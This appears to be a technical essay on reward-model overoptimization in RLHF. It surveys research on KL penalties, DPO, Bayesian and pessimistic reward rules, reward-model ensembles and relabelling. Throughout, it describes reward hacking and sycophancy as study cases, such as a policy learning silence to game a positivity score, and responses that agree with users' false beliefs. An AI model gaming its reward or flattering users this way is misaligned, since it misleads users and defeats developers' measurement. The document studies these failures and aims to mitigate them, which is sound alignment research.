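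This is fair evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a problem for these two models, but it covers only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. If the reward models Gao and colleagues used were light-tailed too, something else made their gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think the cause was dependence between error and quality, meaning that the features a policy exploits to get an undeserved score also make its responses worse, as in Response D. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails.

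### Errors among the best responses

Where the errors lie can matter more than how many there are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, describe each response by its rank $u$ among the reference policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They consider proxies that assign the same ranks in a different order. If $g(u)$ is the true rank of the response that the proxy places at $u$, the optimal policy beats the reference policy with probability

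$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows so steeply with $u$ that the proxy's mistakes about its highest-ranked responses dominate the result. At $\beta = 0.1$, the proxy's top 10% of responses get 63% of the weight.

A proxy that reverses the order of the better half of responses and one that reverses the order of the worse half both order 75% of random pairs correctly. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, optimizing against either proxy produces a policy with a KL divergence of 1.3 from the reference policy. But the first proxy's policy beats the reference policy only 60% of the time, and the second proxy's policy 90%. As the penalty weakens further, the first policy's win rate falls to 50% and the second's approaches 100%. So a reward model's overall accuracy on pairs, the figure that developers usually report,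 is a poor guide to how well a policy optimized against it will perform.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one at a time to produce a score. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the quality of the responses. The initial rubrics agreed with its judgments on 66% of pairs of weaker responses but on only 40% of pairs of stronger ones. (Ties counted as disagreements, so 40% isn't worse than guessing.) The researchers then had GPT-4.1 refine the rubrics by finding criteria that distinguished between excellent responses, which raised agreement on the stronger pairs to as much as 49%.

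With longer training on the initial rubrics, the win rate on medical and financial questions peaked early and then dropped quickly. The decline came much later with refined rubrics. Since the same model wrote the rubrics and judged the results, the win rates show only that the refined rubrics were better at predicting that model's approval. But scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35, so part of the improvement probably wasn't specific to the judge.

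### Why closeness to the reference policy may not protect

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy near text that people might have written, but it measures divergence from a reference policy that predicts such text imperfectly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can be close to a predictive model while being infinitely far, in KL divergence, from the people the model imitates. Suppose people never do something, but the model gives it a small probability because the training data don't rule it out. A policy that matches the model exactly then has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the people.

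The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor. In a situation unlike any in its training data, the predictor must assign some probability to many things a person might do, especially simple patterns of behaviour. A policy can therefore switch to a simple strategy that earns nearly the maximum reward with only a modest, one-time increase in KL divergence. The size of that increase grows extremely slowly with more training data.

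For a practical test, they trained a policy based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student, with the unmodified Mixtral as the student. The reward was a program's rating of how positive the student's replies were, and an empty reply counted as neutral. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. Establishing the silence early on used much of the budget, but maintaining it used almost none, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. With a budget of 10, the policy did the same with moderate success. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations 89% and 85% of the time.

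A budget of 10 lets a policy always do something that the reference policy would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks with silence. If they are right, Mixtral gave this behaviour a higher probability than it has in real conversations, and reinforcement learning exploited the difference. The reward was much cruder than a reward model fitted to comparisons, and the resulting behaviour was not catastrophic. But the experiment supports the relevant step in the argument, that a fairly tight limit on KL divergence can still permit behaviour that no person would show.

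This is also a problem for the response-inference reading, on which the reference policy is the prior. If the prior gives too much weight to odd but simple responses, the posterior will too, and a high score adds to that weight. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference model, though nobody yet knows how to build one at scale. It would give each action only the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses about people assigns, and would use the remaining probability to ask for help.

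### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, so a simple version of the approval reading's explanation implies that it should be less prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarization. The experiments used models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

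Under all three methods, quality rose as KL divergence increased and then fell, though IPO was less prone to this and its largest model showed little or no decline. With weak penalties, most models performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the fit is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

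Rafailov and colleagues think the causes may differ. Comparisons constrain only the responses that appear in them. In the running example, the best fit to a 60% vote for B gives A about 61% and B about 39%, but DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two. A policy that gives A 6.1%, B 3.9% and the rambling response D the remaining 90% fits the votes equally well. In standard RLHF, the KL penalty would rule this policy out unless the reward model overrated D. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a single comparison in an artificial task, and all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences not in the data.

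There is still a prediction error here, because the policy also serves as the predictor of raters' choices, and its implicit reward for D is far too high. But DPO doesn't sample responses and reinforce the ones with high scores. The approval reading therefore can't explain overoptimization only as a search for overrated responses. It also has to include the possibility that a policy can drift towards responses that the comparisons give no information about. In both cases, DPO still has to predict what raters would think of responses they haven't seen, even though it has no separate reward model.

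### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

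$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization only risks doing harm. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify an increase in KL divergence of only about 2.3.

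Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Under either fit, the returns to more data diminish sharply. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of existing samples, so the rule remains untested on trained policies and on human raters.

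The gold model's score doesn't always decline within the range that researchers usually test. *APLOT* (2025) reports that in a best-of-$n$ test, the score from a 27-billion-parameter gold model kept rising over the whole range of KL divergence when the proxy had 8 billion parameters and was trained with a modified method on 40,000 comparisons. The score might still peak at a higher KL divergence, and a less accurate proxy might have made it peak within the tested range.

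At the other extreme, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its proxy reward rose. By the end of training, it had lost 43 percentage points on a larger test, and its answers had grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The recorded KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If that figure covered whole responses, accuracy could differ from the starting model's by at most about 6 percentage points, so the figure is probably an average per token. The total for a long answer would be many times larger, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

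In most of these studies, a model stands in for the human raters. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses repeated human ratings to forecast how much a small amount of optimization against a given proxy will improve responses, as judged by people. That would test the gold-model results against human judgment, although human ratings still measure approval.

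### What better prediction would fix

If overoptimization comes from prediction error, better predictions of approval should delay or prevent it. The evidence on larger reward models, more comparisons, and new comparisons collected during training agrees with this. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $b_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from 10 stages to 100 would then help only as much as going from 1 to 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time.

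In the running example, a few comparisons that included D would lower its score from 4 to −1. At $\beta = 0.5$, D's probability under the target distribution would drop from 68% to about 0.01%, and the average score from raters' choices would rise instead of falling. But the probability of B, which agrees with the user's false belief, would be 49%, up from 30% under the reference policy.

Developers can tell the two failures apart by showing people responses from successive stages of training and checking the same responses for accuracy. If the reward model's score rises while people's approval falls, the reward model is predicting badly. If approval also rises but accuracy doesn't, as Wen and colleagues found, the reward model may be predicting very well. Users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release liked it, so a reward model that predicted their ratings more accurately would not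 have helped OpenAI detect the problem.

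## Overoptimization explained as ignored uncertainty about the reward

A Bayesian would say that overoptimization happens because RLHF treats the reward model's score as a fact when it is an estimate, so responses whose scores are too high beat better ones. This explanation fits the view that RLHF infers a reward, because it implies that RLHF goes wrong by stopping the inference too early. If the explanation is right, a system that tracked its uncertainty about the reward should overoptimize less.

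### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a system chooses among 100 responses whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. If the system picks the response with the highest score, that score averages about 3.55, but the response's true value averages only about 1.77. The rest is error, because the highest-scoring response is usually both better than average and overrated.

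Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about analysts who rank alternatives by estimated value. It occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. In one example, three alternatives are all worth zero, yet the highest of their three unbiased estimates averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures, but the disappointment is still smaller when the alternatives' true values are further apart.

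Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the example with 100 responses, true values and errors vary equally, so the best guess at a response's true value is half its score. The winner's score of 3.55 becomes 1.77, and the disappointment disappears on average. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, its author helped write an article with much the same analysis a year after Smith and Winkler's. Both articles used hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the prior from the alternatives themselves.

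Here the adjustment improves the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because halving every score keeps them in the same order. The curse in this example is the regressional Goodhart effect from the previous section, which slows improvement in true value but doesn't reverse it.

True value can fall if the reward model's errors are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose the model scores 99% of responses exactly, but the other 1% are unlike its training data, and its errors on those have a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that true values have the same distribution in both groups.

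| Number of responses | True value of the winner by raw score | True value of the winner by adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 responses, the highest raw score almost always belongs to an unfamiliar response. The correct adjustment divides the scores of unfamiliar responses by 101 and leaves the others alone, so true value keeps rising. (With vastly more responses, the true value under raw scores would slowly climb again, so the example is consistent with what Kwa and colleagues proved about light-tailed errors.)

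So ignoring uncertainty can cause overoptimization when the uncertainty is uneven, because a single score doesn't show which estimates are unreliable.

### Counting the same evidence many times

The response-inference reading suggests another kind of overconfidence. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ counts the raters' choices ten times. In the running example, this raises the probability of response B, the one that agrees with the user, from 30% to about 96%. Under Bayes' rule, reaching 96% would require ten independent pieces of evidence as strong as the one the developers have.

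Much smaller values are common. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 0.0001, which amounts to counting the evidence ten thousand times.

A small $\beta$ also magnifies the reward model's errors. In the previous section, a reward model gave the rambling response D a score of 4, although raters' choices would have given it −1. With $\beta = 1$, that score multiplies the odds of D over A, the correction, by 55. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

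Repeated counting explains why a policy becomes overconfident, but not why approval falls. If A and B are the only responses, raising the probability of B from 30% to 96% increases the average score, based on raters' real choices, from 0.12 to 0.39, because most raters did prefer B. Developers who want the best response every time have good reason to choose a small $\beta$. The harm comes from counting a wrong score many times, so a full explanation must also cover why the score is wrong.

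### What a posterior over rewards would change

Suppose developers kept the whole posterior over reward functions and trained the policy to maximize its expected reward. For one prompt, the objective would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \mid \mathcal{D}}\big[J(\pi)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y) \mid \mathcal{D}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons. Only the posterior mean of each reward appears. If one response is certainly worth 0 and another is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4, the objective treats them alike.

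Using the posterior therefore changes the policy only where the posterior mean differs from the single score that RLHF keeps. Suppose five reward models fit the comparisons equally well. All of them score A at 0 and B at 0.405, because the data include many comparisons like A against B. The data contain almost nothing like D, and the five models score it at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If developers happen to keep the first model and set $\beta = 0.5$, D has a probability of 68% under the target distribution. If they train on the average of the five scores instead, D has a probability of 0.07%.

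The spread of the scores matters if developers can ask raters again. Suppose the five scores are equally likely to be right, and developers could learn D's true reward before deciding whether to use it. The better of B and D would then have an average reward of 1.44, compared with 0.405 for B alone. The spread is therefore a good reason to show D to raters, though not to give it to users. An agent in an assistance game would consider the value of asking when it plans, but in RLHF developers have to decide when to collect more comparisons.

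Besides asking again, developers might use the spread to train the policy more cautiously. This caution is usually called *pessimism*, and it means lowering the score that the policy trains on as the reward becomes less certain.

### Bayes' rule does not imply pessimism

It would be natural to expect a Bayesian treatment of RLHF to be pessimistic. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual derivation has the opposite effect. They start from the optimality variable $\mathcal{O}$ that Korbak and colleagues used, with $p(\mathcal{O}=1 \mid y, r) = e^{r/\beta}$, and treat the reward as uncertain. Bayesians deal with an unknown quantity by averaging over it (*marginalizing*), which gives

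$$p(\mathcal{O}=1 \mid y) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

To get the same policy from the standard formula, developers would have to replace the score with

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}(y) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

If the reward is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. So uncertainty raises a response's score, especially when $\beta$ is small. This happens because the exponential makes the chance of a very high reward add far more to the average than the chance of a very low one takes away.

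For D, with $\beta = 0.5$, the formula turns five scores that average 0 into an effective score of 3.20. This happens because conditioning on D being optimal also updates beliefs about the reward. It raises the probability that the first model is right about D from 20% to 98%, without any new evidence about D. This is a kind of wishful thinking, and it makes this Bayesian approach a poor guide to choosing responses.

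Hahami and colleagues derive pessimism from a different principle, *distributionally robust optimization*. An imaginary adversary replaces the posterior $p$ with a distribution $Q$ that makes the response look worse, and pays a cost for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}}(y) = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[r(y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

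With a normal distribution this equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, the mirror image of the Bayesian result. The choice of rule makes a large difference to D:

| Rule for combining D's five scores ($\beta = 0.5$) | D's effective score | Probability of D | Average score from raters' real choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model's score | 4 | 68% | −0.62 |
| Marginalize inside the optimality likelihood | 3.20 | 31% | −0.17 |
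| Take the mean | 0 | 0.07% | 0.20 |
| Assume the adversary's worst case | −3.20 | 0.0001% | 0.20 |

The reference policy's average is 0.12, so marginalizing inside the likelihood makes the policy worse than no training. Using the mean already fixes the problem, and pessimism adds no visible improvement. Pessimism would help if most of the five models overrated D. If D were an unusual but excellent response, though, pessimism would do harm because the policy would almost never write it.

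Pessimism is therefore a choice about robustness, not a consequence of Bayes' rule, and it makes sense for developers who distrust their own posterior. A Bayesian can still be wary of D because of the prior. Suppose developers believe, before seeing a score, that rambling text like D is worth −2 on average with a variance of 1, and that the reward model's errors on such text have a variance of 9. A score of 4 then gives a posterior mean of −1.4. This is low because the developers already expected rambling text to be bad, and it includes no penalty for posterior variance.

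Hahami and colleagues also show that three rules already in use are special cases of the worst-case formula. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean of the models' scores, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest of them. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. They admit that using the same $\beta$ for the KL penalty and the adversary is a simplification, because the two settings serve different purposes.

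The variance rule can also penalize too heavily. D's scores have a variance of 8, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the rule scores D at −8, although no model scored it below −4. With only five models, the variance estimate is also typically off by about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, so experiments would have to show whether any of these rules helps.

### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of models that differ in some random way, such as the order of their training data. Researchers use the disagreement among its members as a substitute for the spread of a posterior because it takes less compute to calculate.

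Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and ensembles of five reward models. They also ran it with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among raters. They compared the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

In best-of-$n$ tests with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules achieved higher final gold scores than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating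 overoptimization required a penalty 20 times larger, and the policy performed considerably worse.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalized score. This is good evidence for the uncertainty account, because it suggests that policies drift towards responses on which equally plausible reward models disagree.

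Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a less encouraging result with human comparisons, which left much of the reward undetermined. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, so that test didn't reveal how much they differed. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

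Ensembles helped more when their members had been pretrained separately. In a best-of-$n$ test on summarization, with a larger reward model as the judge, responses chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from the starting model, and the judge's scores still fell in many cases for ensembles with shared pretraining, but rarely for those pretrained separately. Scores from a second judge, which had not trained on the same comparisons, showed more overoptimization than the first judge's.

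Pessimism made little difference in these experiments. The mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues found a clear advantage for pessimism mainly with noisy labels, where their models' scores differed more from the start. Unlike the mean, pessimism also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Comparisons don't fix that point, so it may differ between models on every prompt, which makes the lowest of five scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss that pulled the scores of each pair towards a common zero.

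Training and running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models, as measured by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. But the three outputs share almost all of the network, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such an ensemble will miss many errors that separately pretrained models would reveal.

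### Reward models with a built-in prior

Other researchers put the uncertainty inside a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes each response by how strongly it shows each of many hidden factors. The reward is a weighted sum of these strengths, with the same weights for all responses. The strengths and weights cannot be negative, and both have probability distributions with priors that favour values near zero. A factor therefore keeps a large weight only if it helps to explain many of the raters' choices.

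After training on 40,000 comparisons, this model predicted 74.2% of choices in held-out data, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The correlation between length and score also fell from 0.488 to 0.123 on test pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The researchers attribute this to the prior, which pushes the weights of misleading factors towards zero. If they are right, the gain came mainly from better average scores rather than from caution about uncertain ones.

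The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two language models against their reward model and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight benchmarks. But the individual scores they list give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and about two-thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the trained model to the original 51% of the time, with 18% ties. But one expert judged the trained model worse in 42% of pairs and the other in only 20%. Because the comparison was with the original model, it doesn't show that the Bayesian reward model did better than an ordinary one would have.

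Any method that penalizes uncertainty has to distinguish a lack of data from disagreement among raters. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a wide reward distribution can mean either, so a policy that avoided wide distributions would avoid controversial responses as well as unfamiliar ones, even if the reward model had plenty of data on the controversial ones.

### Asking raters again

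Developers can also use uncertainty to decide what to ask people. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 by training an ensemble and showing people the clips on which its members disagreed most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that this made performance worse in some tasks.

Cercola and colleagues replace the ensemble with a *Laplace approximation*, a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting parameters. Its width depends on how sharply the fit worsens away from those values. To keep the calculation manageable, they apply it only to the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters. They draw a set of scores from this distribution and take the response that scores highest. They then pair it with another strong response, with the response whose chance of losing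 to it is most uncertain, or with a compromise between the two.

After 1,400 comparisons, the best version predicted 59.7% of choices, compared with 56.1% for a reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs. After 3,500, it predicted 63.5%, compared with 54.9%. The second result comes from a single run, and the model trained on random pairs did slightly worse than it had with less data, so chance probably affected the figures. In the larger test, the version that preferred strong rivals also beat the one that looked only for uncertainty (58.7%). That makes sense if the goal is to train a policy, because uncertainty about responses the policy will never write doesn't matter. But another reward model took the place of the raters, and the researchers did not test the resulting policies.

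A simpler approach is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of raters. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled pairs of those answers, and they trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth with every method. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Bayesian inference would also use all the comparisons, since old ones are still evidence, but the larger dataset might have helped for other reasons.

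The starting point for each round's policy also mattered. Restarting from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

### What agreement among reward models hides

Ensembles work when their members make different mistakes, but Eisenstein and colleagues found several mistakes that all the members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of responses were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. When the reward model scored factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves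 fewer chances to be wrong.

The raters had shown no liking for lists, so this was a prediction error, but every member of the ensemble made it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend a pattern in the same wrong direction. Their agreement then makes the wrong prediction look certain. More varied members would help, and so would new comparisons that included many lists, because raters could say they didn't want them.

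Neither remedy works for judgment errors. Suppose the user's belief in the running example is false and many raters share it. All five reward models learned from those raters, so all of them score B at 0.405 and the variance is zero. Pessimism then has no effect, and the policy moves towards B by the same amount whether developers use the mean or the worst-case score. More comparisons from similar raters would only make the models agree more closely.

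Repeated labelling has the same limit. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so new ones could only help. If raters become easier to mislead as training goes on, as Wen and colleagues found, each round would add mistaken labels and make the reward model more confident in them.

An ensemble would reflect uncertainty about B only if its members used different assumptions about raters. Some could treat raters as judging responses on their merits and others could treat them as favouring agreement, the two explanations of the vote considered earlier. Developers can't tell from the comparisons which assumption is right, so they would have to weight the members using other evidence, such as fact-checks or knowledge of how the raters worked.
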